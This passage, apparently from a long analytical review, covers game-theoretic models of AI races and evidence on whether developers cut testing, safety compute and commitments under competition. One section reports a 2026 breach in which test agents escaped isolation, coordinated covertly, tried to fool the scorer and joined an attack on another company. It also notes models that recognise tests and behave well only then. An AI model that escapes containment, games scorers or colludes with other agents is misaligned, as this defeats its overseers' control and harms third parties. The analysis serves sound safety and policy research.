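In all these games, a setback ends the careless player's prospects and leaves its rival free to carry on. This reasonably describes an ordinary product failure, such as a faulty system that customers abandon. But in a misalignment catastrophe, the careful company would also lose everything, as would people who had never entered the race.

Han and colleagues did test a version in which a safe player also loses some or all of its earnings when an unsafe rival suffers a disaster. The thresholds for short races stayed the same, but this is limited reassurance because a safe player that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost no earnings left to lose. Two unsafe players still suffer only from their own disasters, not from each other's. The test also leaves out what a catastrophe would destroy beyond the winnings, including the racers'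 own lives.

The 33 and 78 percent thresholds show when private losses are enough to discourage recklessness. A company deciding how much to risk a disaster that would also kill its rivals and customers faces a different calculation. The setback probability is therefore not an estimate of the probability of misalignment catastrophe, and the difference between safe and unsafe play in these games does not measure how much racing raises that probability.

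## Does a danger that all rivals share stop them racing?

Recent models reach opposite answers on whether a large enough shared danger would lead all rivals to slow down out of self-interest, mainly because they differ on what happens to the danger when one player waits.

### Why the danger can cancel out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) starts from the economics of investment timing. A firm considering a risky, irreversible investment often does well to wait, because it may learn before committing that the investment would be a mistake. The larger the possible loss, the more valuable it is to wait. But if the first firm to invest takes the whole market, a firm that waits may get nothing.

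In Tan's model, two players can each deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is aligned. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is aligned with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is misaligned, both players lose D, including the one that deployed nothing. The follower gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs at the moment of deployment are:

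leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player wants to deploy first once leading pays more than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe does not appear in this condition. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

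Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, S is 0 and D is 1,000. Each player wants to be first once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 262.5. If V is 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower expects to lose 200, so both prefer to lead even though they expect a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D is 10,000, the upper threshold rises to about 2,500 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

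Danger can even speed up the race. Suppose each player believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent. Each then expects deploying first to cut the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 100 if D is 1,000 and 1,000 if D is 10,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of it. On this reasoning, a limited disaster that made AI look more dangerous would speed up the race. The formula also implies, although Tan doesn't pursue this, that a player who thinks its rival is more careful has more reason to let the rival go first as D grows.

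Tan proposes closing the suicide region with a penalty that only the deployer pays, because a cost that falls on one side does not cancel out. The penalty would have to be twice D to make the deployer as cautious as a planner who counted both players' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much money and offers the result only as a guide to the right direction. The other remedy is to share the prize, as with the windfall clause. In the example, the follower would need about 49 percent of the prize, so the winner would give up almost all of its advantage.

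The cancellation depends on which choices the players compare. Tan's condition compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of risk, and includes no payoff for the case in which both wait. In the example with V at 100, neither player would lose anything if both waited, and safety research would have more time, so a player sure that its rival would wait should wait too.

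Tan argues that the race is already under way, so each player should take its rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's result is therefore best read as a claim about the last stage of a race, when a player who is certain that its rival is about to deploy gains nothing from waiting, however terrible the outcome.

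### When two states would both rather stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. In this model a catastrophe can be many times worse than losing the race, whereas in the 2013 race model it was no worse than losing to the most hated rival.

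A state that pauses takes complete precautions, so its victory is never catastrophic. A state that races is 85 percent safe, which means that its victory causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. Racing also makes it more likely to win. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. When both states make the same choice, the front runner wins with probability

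1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

If one state races and the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning rise by a factor of exp(0.15/σ). With equal capabilities and σ = 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent.

The table gives one state's expected payoffs for those values, with W = 1, so that losing is worth nothing.

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
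| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both states would be better off if both paused. When C is 5, each state does best by copying its rival. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. When C is 10, pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races. According to the formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.6, and above about 8.9 both states pause without needing any assurance about the other.

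Both turning points fall if winning matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7. They also fall if σ is higher, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. More luck makes restraint more attractive because a state that pauses has a better chance of winning anyway.

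A capability gap gives the two states different interests. If the gap, Δ, is 0.2, the front runner wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause, even if its rival races, once C exceeds about 1.4. The weaker state joins the pause only if C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the front runner pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

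The paper's case that the world is moving towards a moratorium is weaker than its mathematics. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the new government safety institutes as signs that states see a higher C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. These show that concern about catastrophe is rising, but governments may have come to value winning more as well, so C may not have risen.

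Two features of the game also limit its use for estimating the racing penalty. First, the penalty is 15 percentage points by assumption, because the game assigns a 15 percent risk to racing and none to mutual pausing. Second, a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence with complete precautions, so a pause is not quite a moratorium. An agreement under which nobody built superintelligence would need its own payoff, and the turning points would move.

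States could also cheat after agreeing to stop. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse this temptation. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that would let a country prove what its chips had been doing. In their game, two powers already have an agreement, which is worth 1 to each. A power that secretly breaks it starts an open race, in which winning is worth U and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If p is the probability of catastrophe in the race and q is the cheater's chance of beating its rival, the agreement is stable when

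U × (1 − p) × q < 1

With U at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, a power would need more than a 74 percent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If U is 2, 56 percent is enough. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep the odds closer to even, because the other side could respond before the cheater had built much of a lead.

By the same inequality, cheating is never worthwhile if p exceeds 1 − 1/U, or 33 percent when U is 1.5. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from its condition.) Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this result overstates the stability of agreements, because a power that was sure of winning could use some of its advantage to make the race safer. They also acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI, although the two outcomes are equally bad in the game.

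### When firms can watch each other

In a model where firms choose only once between racing and pausing, they can't slow down and see what the rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can see each other's capabilities and choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. Since g is less than 1, firms that race at full speed outrun the threshold.

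The hazard is zero while the stronger firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard stays the same or grows with the distance, and it continues during a pause until safety has caught up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability rises at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival's capability does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

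In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both develop at speed g, the rate at which safety improves. If they are level and slightly above the threshold, both pause. If they are far above it, they give up on pacing and race.

The logic is easiest to see if the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For two level firms on the threshold, the values of the two paths, relative to current profits, are:

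pacing forever = 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing forever = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing is worth more if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth both firms get from going faster. Permanent pacing then cannot last, because either firm does better by racing.

A second cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing from full speed to g while its rival continues. If λ is above this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does, because the leader's capability determines the danger until the follower catches up. Endless racing by both firms is then no longer an equilibrium.

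Unlike Gan, Fudenberg and Koh do not fit these quantities to data, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose α is 4 percent a month, β is 2 percent, and safety advances at half its full speed.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria, starting level on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 1% a month | Racing, with no permanent pacing |
| 1% to 2% a month | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 2% a month | Pacing, with no endless racing |

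In the middle range, both firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm that slows down needs its rival to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader slows until its rival draws level and both then race again. Slowing gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so it races. It would slow if it expected the rival to start pacing after catching up.

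The "low" risk that allows racing is low only from the firms' point of view. A hazard just under 1 percent a month adds up to about 45 percent over five years. The firms accept it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety progress helps pacing, because firms then give up less growth by staying on the threshold. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.5 and 1 percent a month. But firms that have already gone far beyond the threshold may be unwilling to wait for safety to catch up. With a discount rate of 3 percent a month and a hazard of 1.5 percent, two level firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about ten months. If safety needed longer than that, they would race.

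Pacing also becomes harder when firms keep their strongest models secret until deployment, so that rivals see each advance only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later, so the threat of retaliation deters less. In the example, if the hazard is 1.5 percent a month, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 31 months. If the hazard is 1.1 percent, only slightly above the lower cutoff, they can sustain it with a delay of only up to 5 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

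These results assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and that staying below it is completely safe. Real companies would have to agree on what counts as too far ahead of safety, and a firm that wanted to race could claim that the threshold was higher. The fixed speed g also means that firms in the model cannot improve safety by spending more on it.

### More rivals and costlier precautions

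Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do let firms choose how much to spend on safety. They find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This is close to Tan's cancellation effect, but here the size of the market determines whether firms race in this way.

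If one firm in the model can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Companies would therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size, and UChicago Harris describes extra resources as more likely to help when there are few players. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market.

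*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) concludes that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more reduces recklessness, whereas some other models find that extra rivals make matters worse. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of risky activity, and the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If that is right, persuading the careful companies to be more careful would achieve little.

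The danger of a race depends as much on how far precautions slow firms down as on how many firms are competing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models governments that try to make AI safer by changing the price of computing power. If precautions reduce performance only slightly, developers stay careful even when their capabilities are nearly equal. If precautions reduce performance a lot, which the paper treats as more likely, subsidies that help weaker developers catch up lead everyone to cut corners.

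### What one side's restraint achieves

The models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues are more alike than they look. In the moratorium game, if a state that pauses has no chance of beating a rival that races, its expected payoff with W = 1 is −0.15C, because the rival wins and the rival's system may cause a catastrophe. If the state races too, its payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. The danger lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, and racing is better however large C is.

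The shared danger cancels out only if the rival races. If the rival pauses, racing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and a mutual pause is still stable once C exceeds about 2.3. So the two models imply the same choice when the rival is certain to race and to win. Tan assumes this, while Roussel and colleagues let each state's choice depend on what it expects the other to do.

The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has more influence than either player in Tan's because it is ahead. When it slows down, the danger stops growing, or grows more slowly, until the follower catches up. Its restraint also changes what the rival does next, which can't happen in Tan's model because each side chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a front runner with a lead of several months. A company that is level with its rivals is closer to Tan's case, since the strongest system will be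 about as dangerous whether or not that company slows down.

The models also differ in how much the players have to lose. A firm that counts only its future profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can rationally accept a hazard that would be disastrous for everyone else. A state that values its population's survival at several times the prize for winning would stop much sooner, if it expected its rival to stop too.

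## Have AI developers shortened testing or cut safety work under competition?

The race models predict that developers under pressure will give up safety for speed. Showing that AI companies have done this, and that it made a misalignment catastrophe more likely, requires evidence that testing or safety work shrank, that competition was the reason, and that the risk grew as a result. There is some evidence that testing shrank. The evidence about the reasons is mostly insiders' testimony, and there is hardly any measurement of the effect on risk.

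### Days of testing before release

The leading American AI companies often let a few outside groups test a major model before release. These groups include METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers' reports sometimes give the dates of this testing, as do system cards, which companies publish to describe a model's abilities and risks.

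The blogger miclchen collected these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and checking only some of the results, so individual entries could be wrong. METR's own report gives the same figure for the longest period, the four weeks with GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
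| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
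| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list covers only models with a published figure. It includes no models from Meta or xAI, and none from Google later than Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024).

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. It also reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's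 updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous abilities.

The dates fit the newspaper's account of early 2025, but they don't show a steady decline afterwards. Four months after the story, OpenAI released GPT-5, which METR had been able to test for four weeks. Testers then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight days with GPT-5.5, although the GPT-5.5 tester was SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Some tests were also short before 2025. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, whereas OpenAI's outside testers had worked with versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch that May.

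The clearest drop in testing time for a single outside tester is at Anthropic. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

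The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Only GPT-5's evaluation reached that, counting from the day METR got access. In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked companies for the longest continuous period they had given an outside tester. Two chose "more than two weeks", although the form also offered "more than three" and "more than five".

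Short tests may have causes other than competition. Companies now release models more often, and some releases are small steps. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, and such a model needs less scrutiny than a new generation. Testing methods have also changed. OpenAI recruited experts to probe GPT-4 by hand, while METR runs a prepared set of tasks. Testers also have limited staff. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures some models late and may skip others because it lacks capacity.

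These explanations don't rule competition out, because rivalry may be what makes companies release so often. City AM links the shorter tests to OpenAI's race to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. That is plausible, but stronger evidence would be a record of a company cutting a test short because a rival was about to release. The comparison with GPT-4 is also suggestive, because OpenAI spent longest on testing when it had the fewest close rivals, as the 2013 race model predicts. But GPT-4 was also a larger advance with more unknowns to test.

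### Can automated testing make up for lost days?

A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing, because AI systems now do much of the work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face breach, three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total and analysed about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They could do this only by handing much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

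OpenAI also gave them unusually high usage limits. Pre-release testers do not get the same treatment. The companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question about usage limits all gave outside testers higher limits than ordinary customers. They still capped usage, though, which limits how far automation can make up for lost testing days.

Automation helps most with tests that already exist, but Apollo needed new experiments for Opus 4.6 and did not think it could develop them in time. New tests matter more for misalignment than for most other risks, because a capable model may recognise a familiar test and behave well during it.

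Whether shorter testing raises the risk of catastrophe depends on what testers would have found in the lost days and whether the company would have acted on it. Even the longest test in the table revealed little about misalignment. METR tested GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research or copying itself and surviving outside its developer's control, but did not assess its alignment. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 concerned biology. A fourth or fifth week of the same work would have revealed little more about those models' goals.

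Tests before public release can also come too late. One company told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testers finished only after its own staff were using the model widely, and the institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it begins. A misaligned model with access to a company's computers could do harm during internal use, so the number of days between internal use and public launch is a poor measure of that danger.

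### Computing power and staff

The best-documented case of reduced safety effort is OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work and said that it never got anything close to that amount, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

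OpenAI's promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, 1 or 2 percent in the first year would have kept the promise, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, before any larger share came due. OpenAI later described the promise as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would also include work outside the team. The refused requests are better evidence than the percentage that the team was a low priority, because they don't depend on how the promise is read.

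Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, pressure to launch products took chips away from safety research, as in the race models. But five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said it had existed from the start. Altman and Greg Brockman defended doing more testing of current models and less theoretical work on future ones. Competition, an internal power struggle and a disagreement about which research was useful could each have left the team short of chips, and Kahn's account contains evidence for all three.

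The effect on safety is even harder to judge. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the team's more ambitious ideas stalled because it lacked chips. Nobody can tell whether those ideas would have worked. If they had, losing them would have affected every later model.

Several more researchers left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike. Fortune (2024) names eight, including the co-founder John Schulman. These departures were a loss to OpenAI but not necessarily to safety research as a whole, since a researcher who joins a rival may continue the same work there. In its answers to the 2026 survey, OpenAI lists teams working on subjects such as interpretability, the oversight of AI systems, and models that scheme against their developers. The company has therefore not abandoned safety research, but the list doesn't show how many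 people work on it.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff were on their safety teams. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", and it described the team's work as immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. OpenAI also pointed to a pledge by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation to spend at least $1 billion within twelve months. That pledge covers work on curing diseases as well as on resilience to AI, and it does not show how the company divides its chips between safety and other work.

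Outsiders cannot tell whether the share of computing power spent on safety falls when rivals draw closer, because no one publishes that share over time. Gan's model holds it at 5 percent whether or not companies race. The 1 to 2 percent reported for Superalignment cannot show whether the share stays constant, because it covers one team at one company. If racing lowers the share, Gan's comparison understates the racing penalty.

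### Safety reports and outside grades

Companies also seem to be publishing less about their models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that developers became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before, and that frontier models rarely come with results on responsible AI benchmarks. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that issues guidance for AI developers, reviewed public documents from 13 organisations and found that several leaders were working out what to disclose and how, while much of the field lagged behind.

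How much a company publishes can depend on what it calls a new model. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had published a full report under its safety framework with Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it counted as its last "new" flagship. Google made what it called very minor changes to the later Gemini 3.1 Pro after that model's last round of safety tests. The changes may well have been harmless, but the model card did not mention them.

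Outside testers often can't fill such gaps. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR published it. OpenAI says some findings stay internal, in part because government testers prefer it. METR has said that OpenAI's edits did not change its conclusions, so these restrictions limit what outsiders can learn but don't prove that companies bury bad results.

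A company that publishes a thin report may still have tested carefully and kept the results private. A thin report adds to the risk if rivals then miss a finding they need, or if the company takes less care because nobody can check. The decline that Stanford HAI records doesn't show whether either has happened or whether competition caused the secrecy, although companies have an obvious commercial reason not to describe their models in detail to rivals.

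The *AI Safety Index* tries to grade safety practice directly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares these grades with those from December 2025.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
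| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies with earlier grades, four received a lower grade and one received a higher grade. This is weak evidence that the four did less safety work, because the grades also reflect public statements and policy positions. The institute also added two indicators between the editions, one on harm from companies' products and one on military use. OpenAI's overall grade fell even though it came first in risk assessment, the domain that covers testing.

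The three leading companies have the best grades and most of those behind them have the worst, so the ranking does not show that more competition means less safety either. This pattern fits the 2013 race model, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions. But richer companies can also afford larger safety teams, and would probably score better even without a race.

Competition appears more directly in the companies' own explanations, since some of them cite their rivals when they loosen promises to pause.

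### The incidents of 2026

An accident could be clearer evidence of haste than a grade. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the agents under test were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

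OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for very long periods, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved in OpenAI's many attempts, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more frequent during the training runs behind the main model and that the training had sometimes rewarded it, but the report does not list haste as a cause.

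Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on in the weeks before the breach. Agents in training were already leaving one another notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were communicating by a new route.

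OpenAI's decision to resume the tests after two days is the closest thing to haste in the record. A company with less to lose from delay might have kept them closed until it understood what had happened. But OpenAI does not explain the timing, and it says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Leaders who did not see a danger would have restarted quickly even without a rival.

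METR's inquiry could not settle the matter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the official window was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. Both windows excluded the warnings in May, and the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for repair. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

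METR has since asked for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Investigators would examine what drove the models to misbehave and how training or deployment led to it. To learn whether haste played a part, they would also need to ask about deadlines, staffing and who had the authority to stop a test.

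The breach also suggests that more testing does not always reduce risk. The harm happened during a safety test, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure what the models could do. Running the same test for longer in the same environment would have given the agents more time to escape. The model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a launch date was not an obvious source of pressure.

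Better containment and monitoring would have helped, but they cost money and slow research. OpenAI already had a system that monitored AI agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on its staff's use of coding agents. It says the version it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI does not say why this gap existed, so haste is a possible but unproven cause.

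Developers sometimes hold back despite competition. The *AI Safety Index* notes that companies have judged some models too consequential to release without tight restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, and Fortune reported in August that the company had paused AI training for two weeks. OpenAI faced the same competitors on 27 June, when its staff let the hacking test continue, and on 20 July, when it shut the test down knowing that its agents had probably attacked another company.

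## Do developers keep their safety commitments when rivals press ahead?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out what it would do if its models became dangerous. By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). These commitments were voluntary, so they are a fairly direct test of the race models, which predict that a company will loosen its commitments if it expects its rivals to press ahead regardless.

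### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI wants the safeguards to work against both malicious users and a misaligned model.

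The framework also covers the case in which a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The company reasons that a careless rival makes the world more dangerous, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

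Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI says that staying more protective than the rival is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But if the least careful developer lowers its safeguards again, OpenAI may lower its own again, as long as it stays more protective than that developer and meets the other conditions.

The reasoning behind the clause also fits misuse better than misalignment. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will go to the model with the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards at OpenAI achieve little if an equally capable rival has none. A misaligned model, however, is dangerous wherever it runs, so looser safeguards at OpenAI would add to the danger from a careless rival. If OpenAI applied its own conditions strictly, it would find it hard to justify loosening its protections against misalignment.

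A separate passage lets rivals' models influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk already present from other companies' models. The conditions in the clause about rivals do not apply to that judgement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's. PC Gamer quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they advanced faster than the company could follow its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

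Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The change matters especially for misalignment. One of the policy's thresholds is AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry with such a system be able to argue strongly that the system has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic itself plans, at that threshold, to keep records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish a risk report for outside experts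 to review.

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected careless rivals to overtake it, before any had done so.

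Competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic says its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before laboratory trials finished. Anthropic also blames slow government action and the cost of the higher safety levels. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the strictest standard for protecting a model against theft to be "currently not possible".

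The timing suggests that Anthropic may also have been considering how close its models were to a threshold in the old policy. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. The new policy requires such reports every three to six months, but drops the automatic consequence of crossing the threshold.

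The new policy does contain some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
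| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to copy | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

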